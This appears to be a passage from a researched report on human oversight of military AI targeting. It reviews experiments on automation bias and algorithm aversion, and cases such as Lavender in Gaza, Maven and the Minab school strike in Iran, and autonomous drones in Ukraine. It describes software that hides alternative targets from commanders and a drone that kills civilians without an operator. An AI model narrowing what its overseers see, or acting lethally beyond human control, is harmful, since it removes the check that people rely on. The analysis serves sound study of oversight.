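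For strikes on people, a better rule would be to hold fire whenever the person and the machine disagree, without a tiebreaker. In Berger and colleagues' data, independent human judgments differed from the AI's in roughly 57 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and 27 percent of those where it was right, so the rule would catch many errors but also lose many opportunities. Triage has no such safe default, so a second opinion makes more sense there if a second medic is free.

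Evidence also supports making automated decisions easy to override. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against company reports. Participants randomly assigned to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. A hostile question from a superior would be a harsher penalty for overriding than a few seconds of extra work. Sterz and colleagues suspect that supervisors who must file a report after each override will sometimes let an error pass. An army could equalize the effort by requiring the same kind of short explanation for approvals and refusals, though even that may take too long in triage.

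Pressure to rely less on AI can also distort judgment. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers followed AI recommendations less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14 percent of the recommendations that an unobserved group had accepted. If officers learn that a high approval rate makes them look lazy, some may start refusing strikes or changing the priority of casualties just to appear diligent. Their superiors should review how well they used the information they had, and should not set a target for overrides.

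The case for workload limits is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were impressions from four workshops, which were not designed to find the workload at which people begin to miss errors. Software could choose which outputs a person reviews, but then nobody would see the errors in outputs it judged safe.

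Planted errors could help to find the right workload. A service can slip known mistakes into the queue, increase the pace and see when the hit rate falls. The method works as a measurement, as *EduPanel* shows, but that study does not show that planting errors makes anyone more vigilant. Sterz and colleagues do cite research in which people who met system errors in training became better at spotting them later. The planted cases need some care:

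- Approving a planted strike must not fire anything, and a planted casualty must not delay a real one, so most of this testing belongs in exercises.
- Small tests give rough answers. If a supervisor catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent.
- Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. People who expect many errors have good reason to lower their threshold, and will then seem more alert than they would be on an ordinary night.

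Rare errors and large samples pull against each other, so a good test takes a long time.

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. To find others, auditors have to look at cases where the supervisor and the machine agreed, because these include every error the supervisor missed. In Berger and colleagues' data, the person and the AI were both wrong in roughly one agreement in seven. An organisation that reviews only overrides will never see these cases. An auditor should judge a random sample of agreements without seeing what the person or the machine decided.

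No trial in these sources shows that such audits improve later decisions. Sometimes nobody can establish the right answer, a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise about many supervised decisions in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. For example, a hospital can find out that a low-ranked casualty died, but not always whether an earlier evacuation would have helped.

The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires that people be able to supervise high-risk AI effectively, but on automation bias it asks only that providers enable supervisors to "remain aware" of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the bias also has causes in a system's design and in the organisation that uses it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance. An inspector with a checklist can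 confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. Researchers can instead test whether supervisors catch errors, but this costs far more and may have to be repeated when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using such tests when a checklist gives no clear answer. That may be enough for software that screens job applicants, but for a system that can kill someone or leave someone to die, regulators should want hit and false-alarm rates from the start, measured at the pace supervisors will face in service.

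## What experiments show about people judging machine targeting advice

Hit and false-alarm rates from real operations would do much to show whether supervisors catch errors or approve whatever they see. Without them, the evidence has to come from accidents and from simulations in which researchers know the right answer. Researchers need to look for both automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when it is accurate enough that people should follow it.

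### Two disasters in air defence

When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The plane had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and the ship's crew marked it as a possible F-14 fighter. Crew members then called out that the plane was descending, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing.

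Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. (Lauren Kahn is not the Leonard Kahn who wrote about dignity.) They say that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. In Heller's account, however, Aegis showed only that the plane was climbing. The crew were also probably less sceptical of the computer than the paper suggests. The sailors who called out the wrong altitude had misread the computer, perhaps because they expected an attack, and an order to trust the system more would not have corrected the reading.

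Crews of American Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, relying on the system more than its accuracy warranted. The Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an incoming anti-radar missile, and a crew that believed it was under attack shot the plane down. Ten days later, Patriots destroyed an American F/A-18 after a similar misclassification. Three airmen died in the two incidents. The crew that fired at the Tornado, however, had only about a minute to decide and no independent view of the aircraft.

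*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* cites the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases together as consequences of misconstruing information from automated systems. The description fits both cases, but the *Vincennes* crew needed a clearer view of data their system was already recording, while the Patriot crews needed information from another source.

### Following wrong advice

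Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a task much like the Patriot crews', telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received an identification from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, but in the five easier rounds cadets could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

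The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. When the AI was wrong in an easier round, this group switched to its answer an estimated 18.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3), compared with 8.3 percent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1). Both estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The raw figures, 9.0 and 3.9 percent, are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

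Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A difference in skill could also explain it. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Timing may also have mattered, because the two groups took the test three years apart and AI tools became much more familiar in between. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is evidence against the idea that the cadets' lessons about AI protected them.

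In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, whether the adviser was an AI or a person hardly mattered to the cadets, but they switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". The adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the untested one, so the cadets were responding to a description, as an officer might respond to a manufacturer's inflated accuracy figure. This makes the result less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest when they interpret it as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

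Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. In their first experiment, 135 participants acted as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had been. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that errors could kill children.

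When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their final answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8 percent of the time. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, but they reversed most of their decisions whichever version disagreed.

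The participants took the task seriously. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and those who kept their answers had initially been more confident in them than those who changed them (66 against 49 on a 100-point scale). But unlike most targeting software, the robot had a face and made gestures, and the task required people to remember which symbol had flashed over a photograph, which nobody has practice doing.

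At the other extreme, an Australian Army study found that AI advice had no statistically significant effect (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Trainee officers acted as gunners protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. Software labelled what was on the screen correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The labels made no significant difference to 54 trainees. The researchers then blurred the footage and tested another 27, and again found no significant effect.

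The samples were too small to establish that labels have no effect. When the blurred footage showed someone in military clothing with a rifle, the researchers' model estimated the chance of a correct decision at 87 percent with an incorrect label and 70 percent with no label. Even that 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that would matter in war.

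The trainees judged independently of the software, but they often judged wrongly. In the clear footage, the model's estimate of correct decisions fell from 94 percent when the stranger held a rifle to 32 percent when the same stranger held an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, about two in three trainees would have shot a person holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. Correct labels made no detectable difference. A supervisor who ignores the software can still kill the wrong person, and is then no more useful than one who approves everything.

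### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public showed similar rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 and 45.1 percent, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This comparison is probably misleading. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. If they counted all of those rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer after receiving matching AI advice was counted as averse. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections would be of this kind.

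Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which personnel assess simulated targets, with intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

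One study's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers rather than the software. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

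These experiments are good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically believe a computer over a colleague. They are weaker evidence about whether soldiers approve a computer's advice without checking it. If, to use invented numbers, officers approved 90 of every 100 strikes that analysts recommended and 80 of every 100 that software recommended, they would appear averse to the software but would still approve most of its recommendations. A lower approval rate also does not show that the officers refused the right strikes. Strictly, aversion means rejecting advice that deserves to be followed, and a comparison between two sources of advice cannot show this unless both are equally reliable.

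The effect of collateral damage is similarly ambiguous. The rule for setting the threshold implies that a supervisor should refuse on weaker evidence of an error when a mistake would kill many civilians. But the same applies to a human analyst's recommendation. Extra suspicion of the software makes sense only if it is more likely than the analyst to be wrong about crowded places. It might be, if its designers trained it mainly on military equipment, but officers would need test results to know.

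Surveys also suggest that military personnel are cautious about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for high-level decisions. The officers trusted a system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international regulation. Lushenko concludes that this contradicts earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

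That conclusion goes too far, because an officer can express careful views in a questionnaire and still approve a bad recommendation at work. In Kahn and colleagues' data, participants' opinions of AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. The cadets were more guarded about AI than the public. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly leaned toward agreeing. But this difference in opinion did not explain why the cadets did better.

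### Why the results differ

Kahn, Holbrook and the Australian researchers all gave people wrong advice on purpose, so their results are the easiest to compare.

| Experiment | Could participants check the advice? | Time | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | Yes, from the visible parts of the aircraft | 7 or 10 seconds | Wrong AI advice changed about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's |
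| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, clear footage | Yes, by watching the stranger | Clips of about 20 seconds | No significant effect |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, blurred footage | Less easily | Clips of about 20 seconds | No significant effect |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | No, the symbol had disappeared | As long as they liked, after a brief look | Random disagreement reversed 58% of answers |

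The percentages overstate the contrast. Holbrook and colleagues' figure covers only cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas Kahn and colleagues' figures probably include rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, giving people no reason to change it. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, wrong advice that contradicted a right answer would have changed it about 11 percent of the time among cadets and 35 percent among the public. The public's rate would then be much closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

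Whether people had evidence of their own best explains the remaining pattern. The cadets could look at the wing again, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory that they did not trust, and those who trusted it least deferred to the machine most often. In the Australian experiment, trainees also reported more influence from the labels when the footage was blurred. They said that a wrong label had affected their decision negatively in 45 percent of responses, compared with 34 percent when the footage was clear. The officer who sees a still picture of a truck and a confidence score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, but live video from a separate source would put that officer closer to the position of the cadets.

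Expertise in the subject probably helps for the same reason, because it lets people get more information from the same picture and judge from the raw data. The evidence is mixed, however. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 civilian studies of people working with AI and found that researchers disagree even about whether experts show automation bias. Knowing how AI works is a different skill, and it made no measurable difference in Kahn and colleagues' experiment.

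The advice in all three experiments was about as accurate as a coin toss, so anyone who could do better than chance without help was better off ignoring it. Many of the Australian trainees said they stopped trusting the software after its first wrong label, which was reasonable because about half of its labels were wrong. Holbrook's participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so nothing happened to damage their trust. Soldiers who rarely find out whom a strike killed could likewise go on trusting a poor system.

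Deference did not consistently rise with time pressure across these experiments. The cadets had the tightest limits and deferred relatively little, while Holbrook's participants had no time limit on their final decisions and deferred most. But the tasks differed in too many other ways for this to show that haste is harmless. Ziadeh and Knoche report that some overloaded people accept whatever the AI recommends while others give up on it, and that nobody yet understands why their reactions differ.

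The effect of high stakes also varies. They made the Israeli participants warier of the software, but Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot even after a reminder that children might die. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a 2017 study of drones in which soldiers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when ground forces were under fire, though drone operators contested the findings. Danger may make people turn to whatever they already trust, which could be a pilot for a soldier on the ground or a confident robot for someone with a shaky memory.

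Explanations are the most promising remedy, but their effect is easy to misjudge. Ziadeh and Knoche found that the same kind of explanation made people more confident in one system and more doubtful of another. In the Israeli study, more detailed explanations made participants as willing to approve strikes recommended by software as those recommended by analysts. According to the abstract, the detail also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". It may have helped participants tell good recommendations from bad ones, or it may only have made them more willing to approve both. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in some recommendations, explain those as fluently as the correct ones, and count how many of each the officers approved.

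### Tired crews and accurate machines

None of these experiments shows how a crew would behave near the end of a night shift with missiles on the way. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. The Australian trainees did not have time to get tired, and some found the clips so slow that they felt no urgency. Survey participants who refuse a strike also do not have to face a commander who wanted it or comrades who were relying on it.

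It is unclear which way fatigue would change the results. Agreeing with the machine takes less effort, so exhausted officers might approve more of its recommendations. But a tired or frightened crew can misread a correct display, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, and unintentionally act against it.

The experiments probably make supervisors look more alert than they would be after six months with a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A cadet in their experiment received four or five pieces of wrong advice in a few minutes, but an officer who reviews 20 recommendations a day from software that is wrong 1 percent of the time would see, on average, one error every five days.

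Kahn and colleagues also point out that they tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, software that checks each target for nearby schools might miss one, leaving the officer with no warning and no bad recommendation to reject. An experiment in which the machine always gives advice first and the participant then agrees or disagrees cannot measure how often people would notice such an omission.

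Software can also influence officers by limiting which options they consider. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a case in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and an AI highlights a single building on a screen. An officer might examine that building carefully and refuse a bad strike, but would still have considered only the option the software put forward. Researchers could not observe this influence in the aircraft and drone experiments because participants had both possible answers, friend or enemy, in front of them.

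Individual judgment may matter less than orders. If an army's procedures require staff to accept every recommendation above a certain score, an officer whose trust in the system matches its reliability will approve the same strikes as one who trusts it too much. Kahn and colleagues would blame the organisation for this rather than the officer, and they suggest studying such faults through laboratory experiments with teams instead of surveys of individuals.

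Longer studies are possible. Earlier research had mostly relied on single dilemmas or brief encounters, so Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work with an ethics adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person, over three months. An equivalent study of targeting would give trained crews several days of exercises with software that is nearly always right, and record how they respond to its rare mistakes when they are tired.

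## Whether speed and scale leave time to supervise

Even an alert officer with good information needs time to judge a recommendation. Critics of military AI say officers in recent wars have had too little time, citing evidence from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. Much of that evidence comes from anonymous officials or people with a commercial interest, so each case requires separating established facts from allegations.

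### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures for attack. Its military also has one called Lavender, which holds information about people. The main dispute is over how officers have used Lavender.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. According to one of them, an officer early in the war might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

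The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less directly over the 20 seconds, because the directives don't establish how long tired officers spent examining each target. In January 2026, Talbert still called the reporting politically contested. Israeli personnel in the experiments were warier of software than of human analysts, which also gives some reason to doubt that officers simply trusted the machine, though the experiments didn't measure how long anyone took in the war.

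The software's pace alone would not have forced anyone to hurry that much. A former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the army's systems could produce around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year previously, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. At 100 a day, one officer working an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each. Twenty officers could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 39 working days. If reviews really took 20 seconds, commanders had decided not to wait or not to assign enough staff.

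A longer review would also have needed to check more than whether the target was a man. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were not militants. Most of those 3,700 were presumably men, so confirming their sex would not have revealed that they were civilians.

### Maven and a thousand targets a day

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target. On the same screen, the user can select the target, compare the available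 aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven also uses large language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, to summarise reports and look for patterns.

Analysts are responsible for checking the labels the software assigns, and someone has to order the strike, so people have two obvious chances to stop a mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

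The number of strikes is fairly well documented, at least in government figures, but it is much less clear how many of them depended on AI. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told Democracy Now! that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

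Much of the debate about review time uses a larger figure from CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, published in March 2026. In it, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery said that the military was processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day" and striking most of them. Montgomery works at a think tank, and this was an estimate, not a Pentagon count. It also looks high as an average, because striking most of a thousand targets every day for 38 days would mean at least 19,000 strikes, well above the official total. CSIS, cited by Al-Monitor, estimated that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

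If a thousand targets arrive evenly over a day and one person reviews them all without a break, each gets about 86 seconds. Ten reviewers on duty at all times, splitting the targets, would have about 14 minutes for each.

| Targets per day | Where the figure comes from | One reviewer without pause | Ten reviewers always on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Montgomery's estimate of potential targets | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
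| 500 | Top of the CSIS range for strikes | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 342 | White House total, averaged over 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 300 | Bottom of the CSIS range for strikes | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes |

These times are only a rough guide to what reviewers faced. The three lower figures are counts of strikes, so they exclude any targets that reviewers examined and rejected. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes at least thirty people working eight-hour shifts. If every target must pass through all ten, for example from an analyst to a lawyer to a commander, each person has 86 seconds per target instead of 14 minutes.

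Other omissions make the load look heavier than it was. Staff can review many targets before a war begins, and several listed targets may be buildings on one base that a reviewer can consider together. But targets also arrive in bursts. If half of a day's thousand targets arrive within six hours, each of ten reviewers has about seven minutes per target.

Reviewers can also spend more time on some targets than on others. Ten people on duty at all times have 14,400 minutes a day between them. If they spend two minutes on each of 900 targets that look simple, they have more than two hours for each of the other 100. But dangerous mistakes do not always look difficult, and a school that the records list as a military base could easily be among the 900 targets reviewed for two minutes.

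Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He does not give measured times. How much review a target needs also depends on how accurate the software is. In American military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since other tests in 2023 and 2024. If the 60 percent figure still held, reviewers would be correcting a large share of the labels, which takes far longer than confirming them.

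### What more time would have changed at Minab

One of the sites hit on the first day of the war was a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission said an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

The available information about Maven's part in the strike comes from people involved in that investigation who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. They said military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and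 that preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes instead of hours. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, which is consistent with his view.

If this account is right, extra time alone would not have helped the reviewers, because spending fifteen minutes rereading an out-of-date record would have turned up the same wrong label. A recent picture of the playground might have exposed the mistake in seconds, but only if someone had it and knew to check it.

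Specialists in civilian harm might have done so, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site. The government had already cut most of these specialists. ProPublica reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and that the command refilled only "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. If the team had tried to review all 342 targets struck on an average day, ten people working an eight-hour shift would have had 14 minutes for each target, and one person would have had 84 seconds. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon report that describes similar cuts at the department's centre for protecting civilians. According to the report, the centre let most of its people go and abandoned a database of records while it was building an AI assistant to speed up the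 work.

Since Minab, Central Command has reportedly tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*). This could help if the software compares old records with new pictures and alerts someone when they disagree, but it would do little good if the software relied on the same records as the program that chose the target.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that no one challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. Although checking afterwards would not have saved the children in Minab, the staff could have learned from it how many other records were out of date before they relied on them again the next day.

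### Drones without an operator in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, the question is how much time people had to review a recommendation. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases from Ukraine in which people apparently had no chance to intervene once the drones were on their way.

The first case was an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago, which became widely known in 2026. Ten drones struck a field and killed at least two soldiers. The claim that AI picked out the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He has a commercial interest in being believed, and observers cannot tell from the strike alone whether software or a person chose each victim.

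If the account is accurate, people used their judgment only to choose the field and the moment. That might be enough if they had good reason to think that only fighting soldiers were there and would stay there. But that judgment would not protect a soldier who surrendered after launch, for the same reasons as in the valley example. A boast that everything in the area will die suggests that the drones were not set up to recognize surrender.

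In the second case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that the drone was flying without a link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

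There is strong evidence that the drone in this strike flew itself, but weaker evidence that it chose whom or what to attack. Under the usual definition, it would not be an autonomous weapon if the operators had picked a particular petrol station and the software only guided it there, but it would be one if they had told it to find propane tanks wherever it could. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads the case the second way and says that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". Either way, the drone seems to have killed these people because it could not fly over a building, so better target recognition would not have saved them, though a pilot with a working video link might have.

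Jamming cuts that link, which is one reason armies want drones that can fly without one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone flies under jamming, nobody may be able to verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. Supervisors then lose the later check that Lewis recommends as well as the earlier one. They can still test the drone beforehand, restrict where it flies and refuse to launch it near houses.

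### Options that never reach the commander

Even reviewers who have plenty of time and use it well can review only what they are shown. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this problem the triage trap. It differs from automation bias, in which the person can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

Suppose an enemy headquarters is in one of four buildings, and software estimates the chances at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent but shows only the first building on the screen. A careful officer studies it, sees aerials and parked vehicles, and finds nothing to contradict the recommendation. The officer could study that building for another half hour without learning that the headquarters is more likely to be in one of the other three. With all four buildings on the screen, the officer would realise this and might wait for better intelligence.

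In a training exercise described by Talbert, software monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to recognise a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software gave that camera a lower priority and showed the staff more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst found the role-player only after another sensor suggested that they had left. The analyst rewound the video and recognised their uneven walk. An enemy can exploit such failures, and Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons.

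These are only illustrations, and Talbert presents the hotel case as one. Human staff have always filtered what reaches a commander too, and an ambitious colonel can hide an awkward option as effectively as a program can. But a commander can ask the colonel what else the staff considered, whereas software can show the rejected options only if its designers built it to keep them and display them on request.

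Talbert would require systems to display competing explanations and other possible targets, even if this slows decisions. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the attack. The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, and questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. The person who authorises a strike should also explain in one sentence why this target qualifies now. These remedies are plausible but take time. If that sentence took 15 seconds to write, it would use about a sixth of the 86 seconds. Talbert accepts that some of these steps would be impractical in missile defence, and that people under pressure may treat them as a formality.

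An army could test how serious the problem is by having analysts search a sample of the material the software discarded. If they regularly found targets or explanations as good as those on the screen, the commander would have been choosing from too short a list.

### More lawful targets and less restraint

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, specialists in the law of war, raise a different concern that would remain even if every target were correct and every review careful. The law lets armies spare lawful targets, and they have usually left many alone, sometimes out of mercy or political caution, and often because they could not find them all. Shany and Shereshevsky use the term "principle of restraint" for this gap between what the law allows and what armies do, and argue that targeting software threatens to close it.

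Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose strikes are expected to kill one civilian for every two targets, and a lawyer correctly decides each time that this is not excessive. If both armies attacked every target they found, the slower one would kill about 50 civilians in a year and the faster one more than 9,000. No reviewer would have made a mistake, because each was asked about only one attack.

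Shereshevsky describes this argument as theoretical, not empirical, and says it is an open question whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. Even then, they might strike as widely as their staff could manage. Armies also have limited bombs, aircraft and crews, so they will not attack every target they can list.

The Iran campaign gives the argument some support. In July, Cooper told officials in Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. If so, American forces had struck most of the targets they had listed, which is close to what Shany and Shereshevsky fear. But it also means that the software had not kept producing new targets indefinitely. Feldstein thinks that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. By late November, Iran was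 still attacking American forces in the region.

Among other remedies, Shany and Shereshevsky explore a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if it would cause more than a fixed amount of civilian harm, or allow harmful strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define and that a fixed limit might encourage defenders to put more soldiers among civilians.

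A fixed limit for each strike would also leave the total uncontrolled, as the example of 18,250 targets shows. It would make more sense for a senior commander to supervise the whole campaign, with a running estimate of civilian deaths and the power to slow the strikes. That commander would need to ask what the next hundred strikes are for, a question that someone with 14 minutes to check one warehouse can't answer.

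### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of the software reply that it gives people more time to think because it gathers the data for them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before these tools, staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it (quoted by CSIS). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly thinks AI could speed up the 72-hour cycle in which air forces plan their daily missions, and make it less labour-intensive, while preserving human judgment.

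AI can speed up some tasks without reducing human supervision. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force special operations credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get intelligence to aircraft crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Hearing about a missile launcher sooner gives a pilot more time to decide how to avoid it, without requiring anyone to approve a killing faster.

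For targeting, the reply depends on how many people remain to do the thinking. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If Cukor's percentages applied to the old cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Even if Maven did all the new cell's data gathering, its 20 people could give each target only a third as much thought. Cukor was speaking loosely, and many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts, so the true ratio could be quite different. But the calculation shows how an army can save a great deal of labour and still give each target less thought.

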